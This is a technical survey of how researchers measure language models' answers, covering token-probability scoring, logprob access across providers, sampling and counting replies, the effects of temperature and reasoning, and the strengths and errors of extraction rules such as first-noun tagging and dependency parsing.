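Scoring only the first token avoids the length problem, but it cannot distinguish answers that start with the same token. Suppose the question is which city has the United Nations headquarters, and the model gives "New" a probability of 0.30 and "London" 0.10. After "New", it gives "York" 0.90 and "Delhi" 0.02. A first-token score ties New York with New Delhi and puts both ahead of London. The full strings have probabilities of 0.27 for New York, 0.10 for London and 0.006 for New Delhi. Researchers can score the full strings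 or choose candidates with different first tokens.

### The same adjective after two texts

Common words have an advantage even when every candidate is a single token. If a prompt asks what a person is like, "kind" may get a higher probability than "rude" mainly because people write it more often. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by comparing the probability of the same adjective after two different texts.

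They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standardized American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into prompts such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and read off the probability of each adjective as the next token. An adjective's score is the average, over all the pairs, of

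log [ P(adjective | prompt with the African American English text) ÷ P(adjective | prompt with its translation) ]

Suppose "kind" has a probability of 0.004 after the original tweet and 0.008 after the translation, while "rude" has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0005. "Kind" is more probable both times, but the log ratio of the first probability to the second is −0.69 for "kind" and +0.69 for "rude", so the model associates rudeness more strongly with the dialect. Dividing both of an adjective's probabilities by its general frequency would not change this ratio, because the frequency cancels, so the method needs no neutral prompt.

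For GPT-2, the adjectives with the highest scores were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". The method also revealed associations that more direct prompts did not. GPT-4's top adjectives for Black people included "passionate" and "intelligent" when the prompts mentioned race, but "suspicious" and "aggressive" when the texts used dialect instead.

The researchers also used about 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. Because these tweets are not paired, the researchers averaged the probabilities for each dialect first and then took the log ratio. The order of these steps can change the sign of the result. If an adjective has probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05 for one pair of texts and 0.001 and 0.004 for another, the average of the log ratios is −0.35, but the log ratio of the averages is +0.63. Averaging first gives most weight to texts after which the adjective is already probable.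 The correlation between the adjective scores from the two datasets was 0.83 for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but 0.19 for GPT-3.5. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the low correlation to adjectives such as "musical", which scored highly only with the paired texts.

A log ratio also doesn't show how probable a word is. Probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001 give the same score as 0.2 and 0.1, though the model would almost never write the adjective in the first case. The method was also hard to apply to longer words, so the researchers kept only the 37 of their 84 adjectives that were single tokens in every model.

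### What the providers return

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token in its vocabulary, but companies that offer models over the internet decide which probabilities, if any, to return.

Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. Its documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists the settings that request token probabilities as "ignored" and the field that would contain them as "always empty".

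OpenAI provides token probabilities for only some of its models. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer confirmed that a request for the 20 most probable tokens worked with GPT-4.1 nano. Another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, reports that token probabilities have been unavailable for OpenAI's reasoning models since the first one, o1-preview. These models work through a problem before answering.

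Some later models did return token probabilities with reasoning switched off, according to tests in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. GPT-5.1 gave the five most probable tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave the chosen token's probability but produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. A later post says GPT-5.4 could now return 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists several GPT-6 models and says the available settings differ by model, especially for newer reasoning models. It also gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano, so a study that relied on that model may now be impossible to repeat.

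Access to token probabilities from Google's Gemini depends on the interface. One developer could get them through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, but found no setting for them in the newer Interactions API (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API*). Another, using Gemini 2.0 Flash with an ordinary access key, got the error "Logprobs is not supported for the current model" (*Get logprobs at output token level*). Street and colleagues left Gemini out of their study because they could not get its token probabilities.

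An interface that returns the 20 most probable tokens usually does so only for text the model has generated. With such an interface, a researcher can look up the probability of "guitar" if it is among the 20, but cannot supply "bowed string instrument" and get the probability of each token.

Filling in a probability for a word missing from the top few tokens can distort a comparison between texts. Suppose an interface returns five tokens, and "rude" is among them after one text, with probability 0.03, but not after the other, where the fifth token has 0.02. The researcher knows only that the missing probability is at most 0.02, so the log ratio is at least 0.41. Recording the missing value as zero makes the log ratio impossible to calculate, because it requires dividing by zero. Some programs would substitute a tiny number such as 0.000001, which gives a log ratio of 10.3. If the true probability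 is 0.015, the correct log ratio is 0.69, so the substitute makes the association look 15 times as strong.

Hofmann and colleagues faced this problem with GPT-4, which returned probabilities for only the top five tokens. They used a setting that restricted the model to the 37 adjectives, recorded the top five probabilities, and divided the remaining probability equally among the other 32 adjectives. If the top five probabilities added up to 0.84, each of the others would get 0.005. This method could identify the adjectives with the strongest associations but could not rank the whole list, so they left GPT-4 out of the analyses that needed a full ranking.

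If an interface returns no probabilities, researchers can estimate them by running the same prompt many times and counting the answers, as Wagner and Abend note. This takes a very large number of runs for rare answers. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.004 has about a two-in-three chance of never appearing in 100 replies.

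## Sampling free text and counting the answers

Sampling many replies to one prompt and counting the answers does not require a list of candidate answers, so researchers also use this method on models whose token probabilities they could read directly.

### The procedure

The researcher chooses a prompt, a decoding setting such as the temperature, a number of samples and a maximum reply length. A program then generates the replies and applies a rule to extract the answer from each one. The estimate for an answer is its share of the replies.

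Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, used this procedure on sentences with two possible structures. After "The employees understood the contract", the sentence may end, or "the contract" may be the subject of a new clause, as in "the contract would be changed very soon". They generated 100 continuations of each prompt with GPT-2, stopping after 50 tokens, and another 100 with an older type of network. They cut each text off at the end of the sentence and used a grammar program to identify its structure. On average, GPT-2 started a new clause in 27% of its continuations. The program failed to classify only 0.2% of the texts, and its results matched a linguist's classification on 99% of a sample of 80.

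Sampling can also reveal behavior that a researcher would not have thought to test. Given "Once the child played the piano was", which needs a comma after "played", GPT-2 in one case wrote "ours, it was somewhat expected". Aina and Linzen estimate that 25% of its continuations of such prompts mixed up two sentence structures in a similar way.

### How the shares relate to token probabilities

For any given extraction rule, a model's token probabilities determine how often it will give each answer. Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Transducing Language Models*, state the relation for any program that turns one text into another, and an extraction rule is a program of this kind:

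expected share of answer a = sum of P(text | prompt) over all texts that the rule maps to a

The expected share is the average over many repetitions of the experiment, and P(text | prompt) is the probability of the complete text, including the token that ends it. The equation holds if the program samples from the model's own probabilities, without changing the temperature or excluding any tokens.

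Scoring the bare answer adds up a different set of texts:

string probability of a = sum of P(text | prompt) over all texts that begin with a

Suppose a researcher asks for the capital of Australia, and the model only ever writes these five replies (with invented probabilities):

| Reply | Probability | Correct extraction | First city named |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.50 | Canberra | Canberra |
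| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.25 | Canberra | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 0.15 | Sydney | Sydney |
| "I think it is Canberra" | 0.05 | Canberra | Canberra |
| "Not Sydney but Canberra" | 0.05 | Canberra | Sydney |

A correct extraction rule gives Canberra 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.85. A rule that records the first city in the text gives Canberra 0.80, because it counts the last reply as Sydney. The string probability of "Canberra" is 0.50, since only one reply begins with the word. Dividing that by the total for "Canberra" and "Sydney" gives 0.77. All four figures describe the same model and prompt, and none contains sampling error.

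The string probability can also be too high. A reply such as "Sydney is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra" would add to the string probability of "Sydney", although its answer is Canberra.

Researchers can rarely add up the probabilities of every text that gives an answer, because there are too many texts. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues note that even for a program that only changes capitals to lower case, each extra letter doubles the number of possible spellings, so "hello" has 32. Sampling avoids this sum because the researcher only has to generate a text and apply the program to it.

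*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) combines the two methods. It samples several replies, groups those that mean the same, and adds up the string probabilities within each group. It then calculates the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. For the five replies about Australia, the entropy is 1.28 if every wording counts separately and 0.42 if the four Canberra replies count as one, so most of the variation was in the wording.

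### Sampling error

The share in a sample differs from the expected share by chance. For n independent replies and an expected share of p, the typical size of the difference is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.85 and 100 replies, the standard error is 0.036. About 95% of such experiments would give Canberra a share between 0.78 and 0.92, so one experiment cannot reliably distinguish an expected share of 0.85 from one of 0.80. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 1,275 replies. More replies would not correct the error from a bad extraction rule. With 10,000 replies, the first-city rule would still give about 0.80, with a standard error of 0.004.

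Rare answers need far larger samples. Getting a standard error of one-tenth of the share takes 18 replies when the share is 0.85, but 99,900 when it is 0.001. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, a study of how often models reproduce passages from their training text, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also put the second figure at about 100,000. A researcher needs about 300 replies just to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer with a probability of 0.01 at least once. When an answer's probability is far below one in n, its count in n replies is almost always zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a count cannot distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one that is ten billion times smaller.

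For a rare answer with a known wording, scoring takes much less computation than sampling, because a single run of the model gives the exact probability of that string. For answers with many wordings, Cooper and colleagues use a search that keeps the most probable partial texts at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished texts that match. This total cannot exceed the true probability. In one test, it reached 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples, using about as much computation as 20 samples.

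### What greedy decoding hides

Many researchers avoid sampling error by generating a single reply with greedy decoding. For the question about Australia, this always produces "Canberra", so the results don't show that 15% of sampled replies say Sydney.

Greedy decoding can also return a minority answer. Suppose a model replies "Sydney" with probability 0.40 and has three other possible replies that name Canberra, each with probability 0.20 and a different first word. Greedy decoding gives Sydney every time, although 60% of sampled replies would name Canberra.

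Cooper and colleagues found a similar case when they gave Llama 1 13B the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. When they sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had a 14% chance of continuing with the exact words of the book. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different text, so a greedy test that required an exact match would have missed the memorised passage. The exact continuation and two close variants, one of which was the greedy text, had a combined probability of 36%.

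In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested models after training meant to make them forget certain texts. They asked which number would replace bus route 666. One model's greedy reply began "Glory be to God, our creator", but at least one of its 64 sampled replies gave the correct number, 669. This is weak evidence that the model remembered the text, because 669 is easy to guess from a question that mentions 666. The number also appeared in a sample from a model labelled "Retrain", which normally means one retrained without the material to be forgotten.

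Reisizadeh and colleagues measure the chance that at least one of k replies contains the answer. If c of n sampled replies contain it, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. If 15 of 100 replies say Sydney, the chance that at least one of 10 does so is 82%. This measure suits cases where a single leak does harm. It would be a poor measure of belief, because it would credit the model with Sydney as well as Canberra.

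Greedy decoding loses information about numerical answers too. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) examines models that grade text. If a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to a score of 4, 0.35 to a score of 3 and 0.25 to a score of 2, greedy decoding records 4, while the average weighted by probability is 3.15. The weighted average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

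### How temperature changes the shares

Sampling at temperature τ raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. As *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) explains, a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature, the answer counts estimate probabilities under an altered distribution.

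In the Australian example, suppose the first token settles the whole reply. Canberra's expected share then changes with the temperature as follows:

| Temperature | Correct extraction | First city named |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.4% | 92.6% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 70.1% |

The extraction error also depends on the temperature. At 0.5 the model hardly ever writes "Not Sydney but Canberra", so the first-city rule looks almost perfect, but at 2 it is wrong by 11 percentage points. Researchers should therefore recheck an extraction rule before using it at a different temperature.

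Lowering the temperature doesn't always raise the majority answer's share. Suppose the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.40 and three Canberra replies 0.20 each. If the Canberra replies start with different words, a temperature of 0.5 lowers Canberra's share from 60% to 43%. If they all start with "The" and differ only later, "The" has a probability of 0.60 at the first step, and the same temperature raises Canberra's share to 69%.

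*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains that the difference arises because temperature adjusts the probabilities of next tokens without regard to the answers they lead to. Squaring the probability of each complete reply and rescaling would give Canberra 43% in both cases. In the paper's example, replies that begin with a certain token have 31% of the probability at a temperature of 0.5, but 21% after the probabilities of complete replies are squared and rescaled. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two operations differ in general. Low temperature tends to favour tokens with many possible continuations, even if each continuation is improbable.

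In Aina and Linzen's experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 reduced GPT-2's share of new clauses from 27% to 23%. Nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a set total probability, reduced it to 22% when the total was 0.6. Both settings made the model's preference for the simpler structure look somewhat stronger than it was.

### Length limits and examples in the prompt

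Some researchers count an answer as correct if it appears among the first k tokens of a reply. If each word in the Australian replies is one token, this check finds "Canberra" in 50% of replies when k is 1, 80% when k is 4 and 85% when k is 5. When k is 5, it also finds "Sydney" in 20% of replies. The two shares add up to 105% because "Not Sydney but Canberra" counts for both cities.

A longer limit can also include text unrelated to the question. Wu and colleagues gave the base model Llama2-7B a list of Nobel laureates and their birth years, ending with "Peter Grünberg". The model produced "1939, Albert Szent-", the right year followed by the start of another laureate's name. A few more tokens would probably have included a second year, which could match the expected answer by chance when the first is wrong.

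Examples in the prompt reduce both problems because they make the answer come sooner, as they did for Grünberg's birth year. Full-sentence examples had this effect even when the years in them were wrong, and when the people were called "Author-1" and "Author-2". For Australia, examples might shift the probability of the longer Canberra replies to the bare word, giving "Canberra" 0.85 and "Sydney" 0.15. The string probability and both extraction rules would then agree.

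False examples harmed the model's answers more in the bare list, which has no words to explain what the numbers mean. With wrong years in the list, the model answered 2007 for Grünberg.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The expected share of an answer then covers every line of reasoning the model might follow:

P(answer | prompt) = sum of P(reasoning | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, reasoning) over all reasoning texts

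Suppose 80% of the reasoning texts lead to Canberra and 20% to Sydney, and after each text the model assigns 0.99 probability to the city it reached and 0.01 to the other. Canberra's expected share of the answers is 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.794. A researcher who reads Canberra's probability after only one reasoning text will find either 0.99 or 0.01. If the researcher makes the model answer immediately, the probability measures what the model can do without reasoning and may be different again.

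Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, read the probabilities after the reasoning. They tested whether models give in when a user suggests a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-30B, they used two phases:

1. The model reasons for up to 2,048 tokens at temperature 0, and stops when it produces four hash signs, the agreed signal that the answer comes next.
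2. The program closes the reasoning, adds the hash signs itself and requests the 20 most probable next tokens. It records the answer letter with the highest logprob, treating any letter outside the 20 as having no chance.

The logprobs in the second phase apply to one line of reasoning and do not show what the model might have concluded through different reasoning. The program also obtains a letter even when the model runs out of tokens halfway through its reasoning.

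The reply format of a third model, gpt-oss-20b, did not allow this, so Han and colleagues extracted the letter from its complete reply. They left out replies with no recognisable answer when calculating accuracy, but included them when reporting the extraction rate, the share of replies from which the program obtained an answer. Both figures matter because if 80 of 100 replies contain a recognisable answer and 60 are right, accuracy is 75% among those 80 but 60% overall.

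Such losses can be large. When the researchers prepared training data with gpt-oss-20b, removing faulty replies cut the number of questions from 4,998 to 4,288. Most of those replies had reached the token limit before giving an answer. If harder questions lead to longer reasoning, the remaining questions will be easier on average.

*CALIBER* (2026) makes a related distinction for models that state their confidence in words or numbers. Confidence stated before reasoning is about the model's chance of answering the question correctly, while confidence stated afterwards is about whether the answer it gave is right.

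Probabilities read after reasoning tend to be too high. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had seven models answer MMLU questions both directly and after reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter for every model, and more for wrong answers than for right ones. On questions where a model chose the same letter both times, the average gap between probability and accuracy grew from 6 to 21 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7 to 9 for GPT-4o.

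Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found much the same in newer models that answer questions about images. They attribute this to the model usually settling on an answer during its reasoning, which makes that answer highly probable by the time the model formally gives it, whether or not it is right. To test this, they hid every mention of the answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning and recalculated the same answer's probability. They then measured how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hiding the answer raised the score from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model achieved without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

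Counting answers usually fared better than the string probability when the model reasoned. On a test of visual mathematics, reasoning lowered the string probability's result from 0.43 to 0.22 but raised the result for agreement among ten sampled replies from 0.35 to 0.68. On a test of recognising pet breeds, where reasoning did not improve the model's accuracy, agreement became less informative, and its result fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

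A researcher can also read the probability partway through the reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer. Its confidence usually jumped at a single sentence and then barely changed, even when the model later generated text questioning or rechecking its answer. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

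To check whether the later text mattered less, Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes were in the text up to the jump, and in 95% when they were after it. The study left out questions that a model answered correctly without reasoning, so its results may not apply to simple facts such as capital cities, where a model may favour the right answer from the start.

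## Taking the first noun or adjective as the answer

To count sampled replies, a researcher needs a rule for extracting the answer from each one. One of the simplest is to take the first noun, or the first adjective if the question is about a property, such as the colour of a banana. Both rules work well on one-word replies but often fail on full sentences.

### The procedure

A part-of-speech tagger is a program that labels each word in a text as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. The first-noun rule uses one as follows:

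1. Label every word in the reply.
2. Go through the words from left to right and stop at the first noun.
3. Record that word, usually in its dictionary form, so that "Dogs" and "dog" count as the same answer.
4. If the reply contains no noun, record "no answer".

The first-adjective rule selects an adjective instead. The researcher also has to decide whether names count as nouns under the first-noun rule, because taggers usually label "Munich" differently from "city".

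Free taggers such as spaCy and NLTK can process thousands of replies quickly, and the same version normally gives the same result every time. The rules also need no list of candidate answers.

Takmaz, Pezzelle and Fernández (2024), in *Describing Images Fast and Slow*, applied the first-noun rule to about 4,600 spoken Dutch descriptions of photographs. The rule suited their question, which was where people start when they describe a scene. They tried three versions of spaCy for Dutch, checked 50 descriptions from each by hand, and chose the version with the fewest errors. They skipped the words "photo", "number" and "couple", and found a noun in all but seven descriptions.

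Taking the first noun as the answer would have been a poor way to tell what the photographs showed. In six descriptions of a busy pier, the first noun (in translation) was "pier" three times and "street", "place" and "entrance" once each. The speaker whose first noun was "street" went on to name the pier.

### Prompts that suit the rule

The rule is safest when the prompt calls for a one-word reply. Testoni, Sprott and Pezzelle (2024), in *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs*, showed models pictures with a red box around one object and asked for "the first name that comes to mind". For one picture, the paper prints six replies from LLaVA 1.5, a model that takes both images and text. Four are "jet" and two are "plane", so almost any rule would extract the right word. The researchers sampled 20 replies per object, removed faulty ones such as empty replies and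 repetitions of the question, and kept 10. They used NLTK to find the nouns.

An unfinished sentence can have the same effect. *FAIRBELIEF* (Setzu, Marchiori Manerba and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "The girl dreams of being a", which models might complete with "model", "nurse" or "princess". But a correctly extracted noun can still be the wrong kind of answer. After "They should work as", where "they" referred to one person, models often continued with "team", "couple" or "family".

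The wording of the prompt also affects how often the answer is an adjective. Apidianaki and Garí Soler found that most of BERT's top predictions were adjectives, but that prompts like "a balloon can be ____" tended to produce past participles. If a model wrote "inflated" here, a tagger might label it a verb, and the first-adjective rule would skip it. The researchers avoided this problem by counting any word that WordNet, an electronic dictionary, lists as an adjective. This was enough for single words, but a dictionary cannot show how a word is used in a sentence.

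### How the rules go wrong

There seems to be no large published test of how often either rule picks the wrong word in language models' replies. The replies in this table are constructed to show the main types of error:

| Problem | Reply | Rule | Recorded | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun modifying another noun | "A river fish" | First noun | river | fish |
| Word for a type | "A kind of fish" | First noun | kind | fish |
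| Rejected answer | "Not a fish but a mammal" | First noun | fish | mammal |
| Restated question | "The colour of a banana is yellow" | First noun | colour | yellow |
| Descriptive adjective | "Ripe bananas are yellow" | First adjective | ripe | yellow |
| Noun or adjective | "Orange, like a sweet potato" | First adjective | orange or sweet | orange |
| Several answers | "Red, green or yellow" | First adjective | red | all three |
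| Number | "Eight legs" | First noun | leg | eight |
| Opening phrase | "Good question! They are yellow" | First adjective | good | yellow |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, as a large language model" | First noun | language | no answer |

The first-adjective rule would record "sorry" from the same refusal. It would correctly record "yellow" from "The colour of a banana is yellow", but it would record "usual" from "The usual colour of a banana is yellow".

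Taking the first noun or adjective also distorts the answers' shares when a reply lists several. If a model always describes apples as "red, green or yellow", "red" gets a share of 100% and the other two colours get 0%.

Compound nouns probably cause many of the errors in questions about categories and occupations. Lauer (1995), in *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, describes them as frequent and highly ambiguous, and gives the example "styrofoam dinner plates", from which the rule would take "styrofoam". In *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021), the jobs GPT-2 gave to men and women included truck driver, software engineer and sales representative. The first-noun rule would reduce these to "truck", "software" and "sales". Men made up over 90% of GPT-2's software engineers, but "software" alone would not distinguish them from people in other jobs that begin with that word. "Social worker" would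 become "worker", because "social" is an adjective.

The tagger's labels usually don't show when this happens. *On the Generation, Structure, and Semantics of Grammar Patterns in Source Code* (2020) tested taggers on names in computer programs and found that they tended to label a noun that modifies another noun as an ordinary noun. With such labels, both words in "truck driver" would count as possible answers, and the rule would take "truck".

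Opening phrases can hide every answer a model gives. Testoni and colleagues also asked models "What do you see in the image?" and printed several replies about one wooden object with holes in it. The first-noun rule would give these results for two of the models:

| Model | What its replies called the object | First noun in each reply |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | an object resembling a paddle, a pizza cutter, a spoon | image, image, image |
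| BLIP-2 | a stick, a toothbrush holder, a spoon holder, a spatula | stick, toothbrush, spoon, spatula |

All three LLaVA replies begin with "The image features a wooden", so the rule would record perfect agreement even though the model described the object in three different ways. This could mislead a researcher who treats stability as a sign of belief. The first-adjective rule would record "wooden" from all seven replies, which is a reasonable answer to a question about the material. But a third model, FROMAGe, wrote "The image is a visual representation of the tool", from which the rule would record "visual".

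For this prompt, Testoni and colleagues searched the replies for words from a list of colours and a list of textures. This avoids picking up words like "image" and "visual", but some of the listed colour words, including "orange", "peach" and "salmon", also name things. Searches for objects have the same problem. In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) collected mentions of objects from image captions and had to exclude "orange" where it meant the colour. They also removed compounds such as "hot dog" and "teddy bear", which contain the name of an animal but do not refer to one.

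The first-noun rule can miss numbers because taggers usually label them separately from nouns and adjectives. Llama2-7B's reply about Peter Grünberg's year of birth was "Munich in 1939 and obtained". The rule would record "Munich", or nothing if names do not count. When Wu and colleagues added examples to the prompt, the model wrote "1939 and has a birthday", and the rule would record "birthday".

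Refusals can be common on sensitive subjects. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, found in early tests that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused about a third of their prompts, so they turned off its safety settings. If they had applied the first-adjective rule to replies that began with an apology, they might have recorded "sorry" as one of the most common descriptions of the groups they were studying.

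The extraction rate would not reveal most of these errors, because nearly every English sentence contains a noun. The first-noun rule therefore almost always returns a word, even when the reply is a refusal. To find the errors, a researcher has to read a sample of the replies and compare them with the recorded words.

### Why the errors do not average out

These errors depend on how a model writes, so a large sample doesn't reduce them as it would random errors. Suppose two models both know the colours of 80 out of 100 things. One replies with just the colour 90% of the time and the other 40% of the time, whether or not they know the answer. Otherwise, both write sentences such as "Ripe bananas are yellow", where the first adjective isn't the colour. The rule would give the first model a score of 72 and the second a score of 32.

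If the researcher then added "Answer in one word" to the prompt and both models complied, both would score 80. The second model's score would rise by 48 points, which could look as if the new prompt had helped it recall the colours.

Hsu and colleagues found a similar effect in CHAIR, a widely used measure of how often image captions mention things that are not in the picture. CHAIR searches for object names anywhere in a caption and counts an error if the object is absent from the picture. It therefore counts "cars" in "no cars are visible" and "people" in "a bench for people to sit on" as errors, although neither caption claims the object is there. It can also count an object that the model mentions only as a possibility or as part of a painting.

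The researchers collected captions from five models and had GPT-4o judge whether each mention was a claim. Two people checked 250 of the labels and agreed with about 91% of them. For LLaVA 1.5, 1.3% of mentions were not claims, compared with between 4.2% and 5.0% for the four newer models. The newer models also made far fewer real errors, so mentions wrongly counted as errors had a much larger effect on their results.

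Their figures imply that in 1,000 mentions by LLaVA 1.5, CHAIR would count about 256 real errors and 6 false ones. For InternVL3, one of the newer models, it would count about 46 real errors and 23 false ones. Across the four newer models, false errors made up 28% to 37% of the errors counted, compared with about 2% for LLaVA 1.5. Hsu and colleagues point out that a developer could improve a model's score by making the model hedge or use negation less often, without making its captions more accurate.

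These percentages apply to CHAIR, which counts every mention, not to the first-noun rule, which records one word per reply. But like CHAIR, the first-noun rule does not distinguish a word used in a claim from one used in a denial or a mere possibility. An extraction rule that worked well on an older model may therefore need rechecking on a newer one.

### Searching the ends of a reply

Another option is to search only the beginning and end of a reply, where a model is likely to state its answer. In *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) used such a rule to test what models infer from words such as "because" and "although". They asked about invented things, for example whether "feps" are leafy vegetables, or whether "Wugfest" started before "Daxday". They told the models to answer with only "Yes" or "No", or the name of one event.

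They compared the probabilities of the possible answers for most models. One model reasoned before answering, so they used a program to extract its answers from the text. The program first looked for an answer in a box, the format they had requested. If there was none, it removed phrases such as "the answer is" and checked whether the first or last few characters were "yes" or "no". For questions about events, it looked for an event's name at the start or end of the text. Models do not always copy invented words correctly, so the program also recognised two misspellings of "Blicketbash".

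This rule ignores words in the middle of a reply, where a model may mention an answer only to reject it. It works well if the model follows the instruction to answer briefly, but other replies can defeat it. "Nothing in the sentence settles this" begins with the letters "no", although it is not a "no". "Wugfest started before Daxday" has an event's name at each end, so the program also needs a way to choose between them. (Both replies are constructed.)

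A researcher could also record the last adjective instead of the first. This would give the right answer, "yellow", for "Ripe bananas are yellow", but it would take "ripe" from "Bananas are yellow when ripe".

### Counting every noun, adjective and verb

Long texts such as stories often contain no single answer, so some researchers count many of the words instead. Ostrow and Lopez asked three models to describe people of different genders and sexualities and to write stories about them. They used spaCy to find all the nouns, adjectives and verbs in 50 texts per group. The most frequent words were mostly generic, such as "eyes", "hair", "village" and "town", and differed little between groups.

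To find the words that distinguished the groups, the researchers divided each word's probability in texts about one group by its probability in general:

ratio = P(word | texts about the group) ÷ P(word | no particular group)

Suppose "village" makes up 1% of the words in texts about lesbians and 1% in texts in general, while "justice" makes up 0.3% of the words in texts about lesbians and 0.1% in general. The ratio is 1 for "village" and 3 for "justice", so "justice" ranks higher although it is less common. In the real texts, this method showed that the models often used words associated with struggle, such as "challenges" and "justice", for nonbinary people, bisexuals and lesbians.

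The ratio also picked out words with no obvious connection to a stereotype. GPT-3.5's top five included "dragon" for men and "mountains" for both women and lesbians. With only 50 texts per group, a few stories about dragons could put that word near the top.

Counting every word avoids the problem of choosing one, and an opening phrase that appears in every group's texts has little effect on the ratio. But the method measures which words a model uses when writing about a group, and those words may not describe the group. In one story, villagers condemn a bisexual character as "a deviant, a threat to the village's morals". A count would include "deviant" and "threat" whether the story supported or criticised the villagers' opinion.

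## Using sentence structure to find the answer

A dependency parser helps an extraction program more than a list of nouns and adjectives does, because the program can follow the parser's links between words to the answer.

Researchers used parsers to collect facts from encyclopedias well before they applied them to language models. *Two Is Bigger (and Better) Than One* (Flati, Vannella and colleagues, 2014) uses one to work out what kind of thing each English Wikipedia page describes. The program parses the page's first sentence and takes the noun after "is", skipping words such as "kind". It also takes any nouns joined to that one by "and". Reading a language model's replies this way also requires handling pronouns and denials.

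### The procedure

Suppose a researcher has asked a model what a violin is. A program could extract the answer like this:

1. Split the reply into sentences and parse each one. If the model was completing an unfinished sentence, parse the prompt and the continuation together.
2. Replace pronouns with the things they refer to, so that "it" becomes "violin".
3. Look for a clause whose subject is the violin.
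4. Take the complement of "is". For most other verbs, take the object, such as "seeds" in "Finches eat seeds".
5. If this word is "kind", "type" or similar, move to the noun after "of".
6. Record the full phrase, such as "string instrument", and its head noun, "instrument".
7. If "not" or "never" applies to the answer, discard it and keep looking.
8. If "and" or "or" connects the answer to others, record those too.
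9. If no clause fits, record "no answer".

In step 3, the program has to look beyond the root of the sentence, because the statement it needs may be in a dependent clause. In "I think this is very interesting", an example from Universal Dependencies (a scheme for labelling sentences in many languages), the root is "think", and the statement about "this" is in a clause that depends on it. The program also has to accept longer subjects that contain the thing in the question. In "The colour of a banana is yellow", the subject is "colour" and "banana" depends on it.

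Step 5 needs a list of words to skip. Flati and colleagues' list includes "one", "species" and "genus". Their program extracts "deity" from "Apollo is one of the most important and complex of the Olympian deities". In *Enhanced English Universal Dependencies* (2016), Schuster and Manning treat "a bunch of people" and "a panel of experts" similarly, making "people" and "experts" the head nouns. They also rely on a list, because grammar alone does not distinguish these phrases from other phrases with "of".

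If the list of words to skip is too long, it causes new errors. Boella and Di Caro (2013) use the example "An Archipelago is a chain of islands" in *Extracting Definitions and Hypernym Relations relying on Syntactic Dependencies*. If the program skipped "chain", it would record that an archipelago is an island.

Grammar only partly shows whether a sentence negates an answer. In "A violin is not a guitar", the parser attaches "not" to "guitar", and the program discards the answer. The parser would make the same link in "A violin is not just a string instrument", and the program would discard a correct answer. "I doubt that a violin is a guitar" contains no "not", so the program would also have to check the main verb, "doubt".

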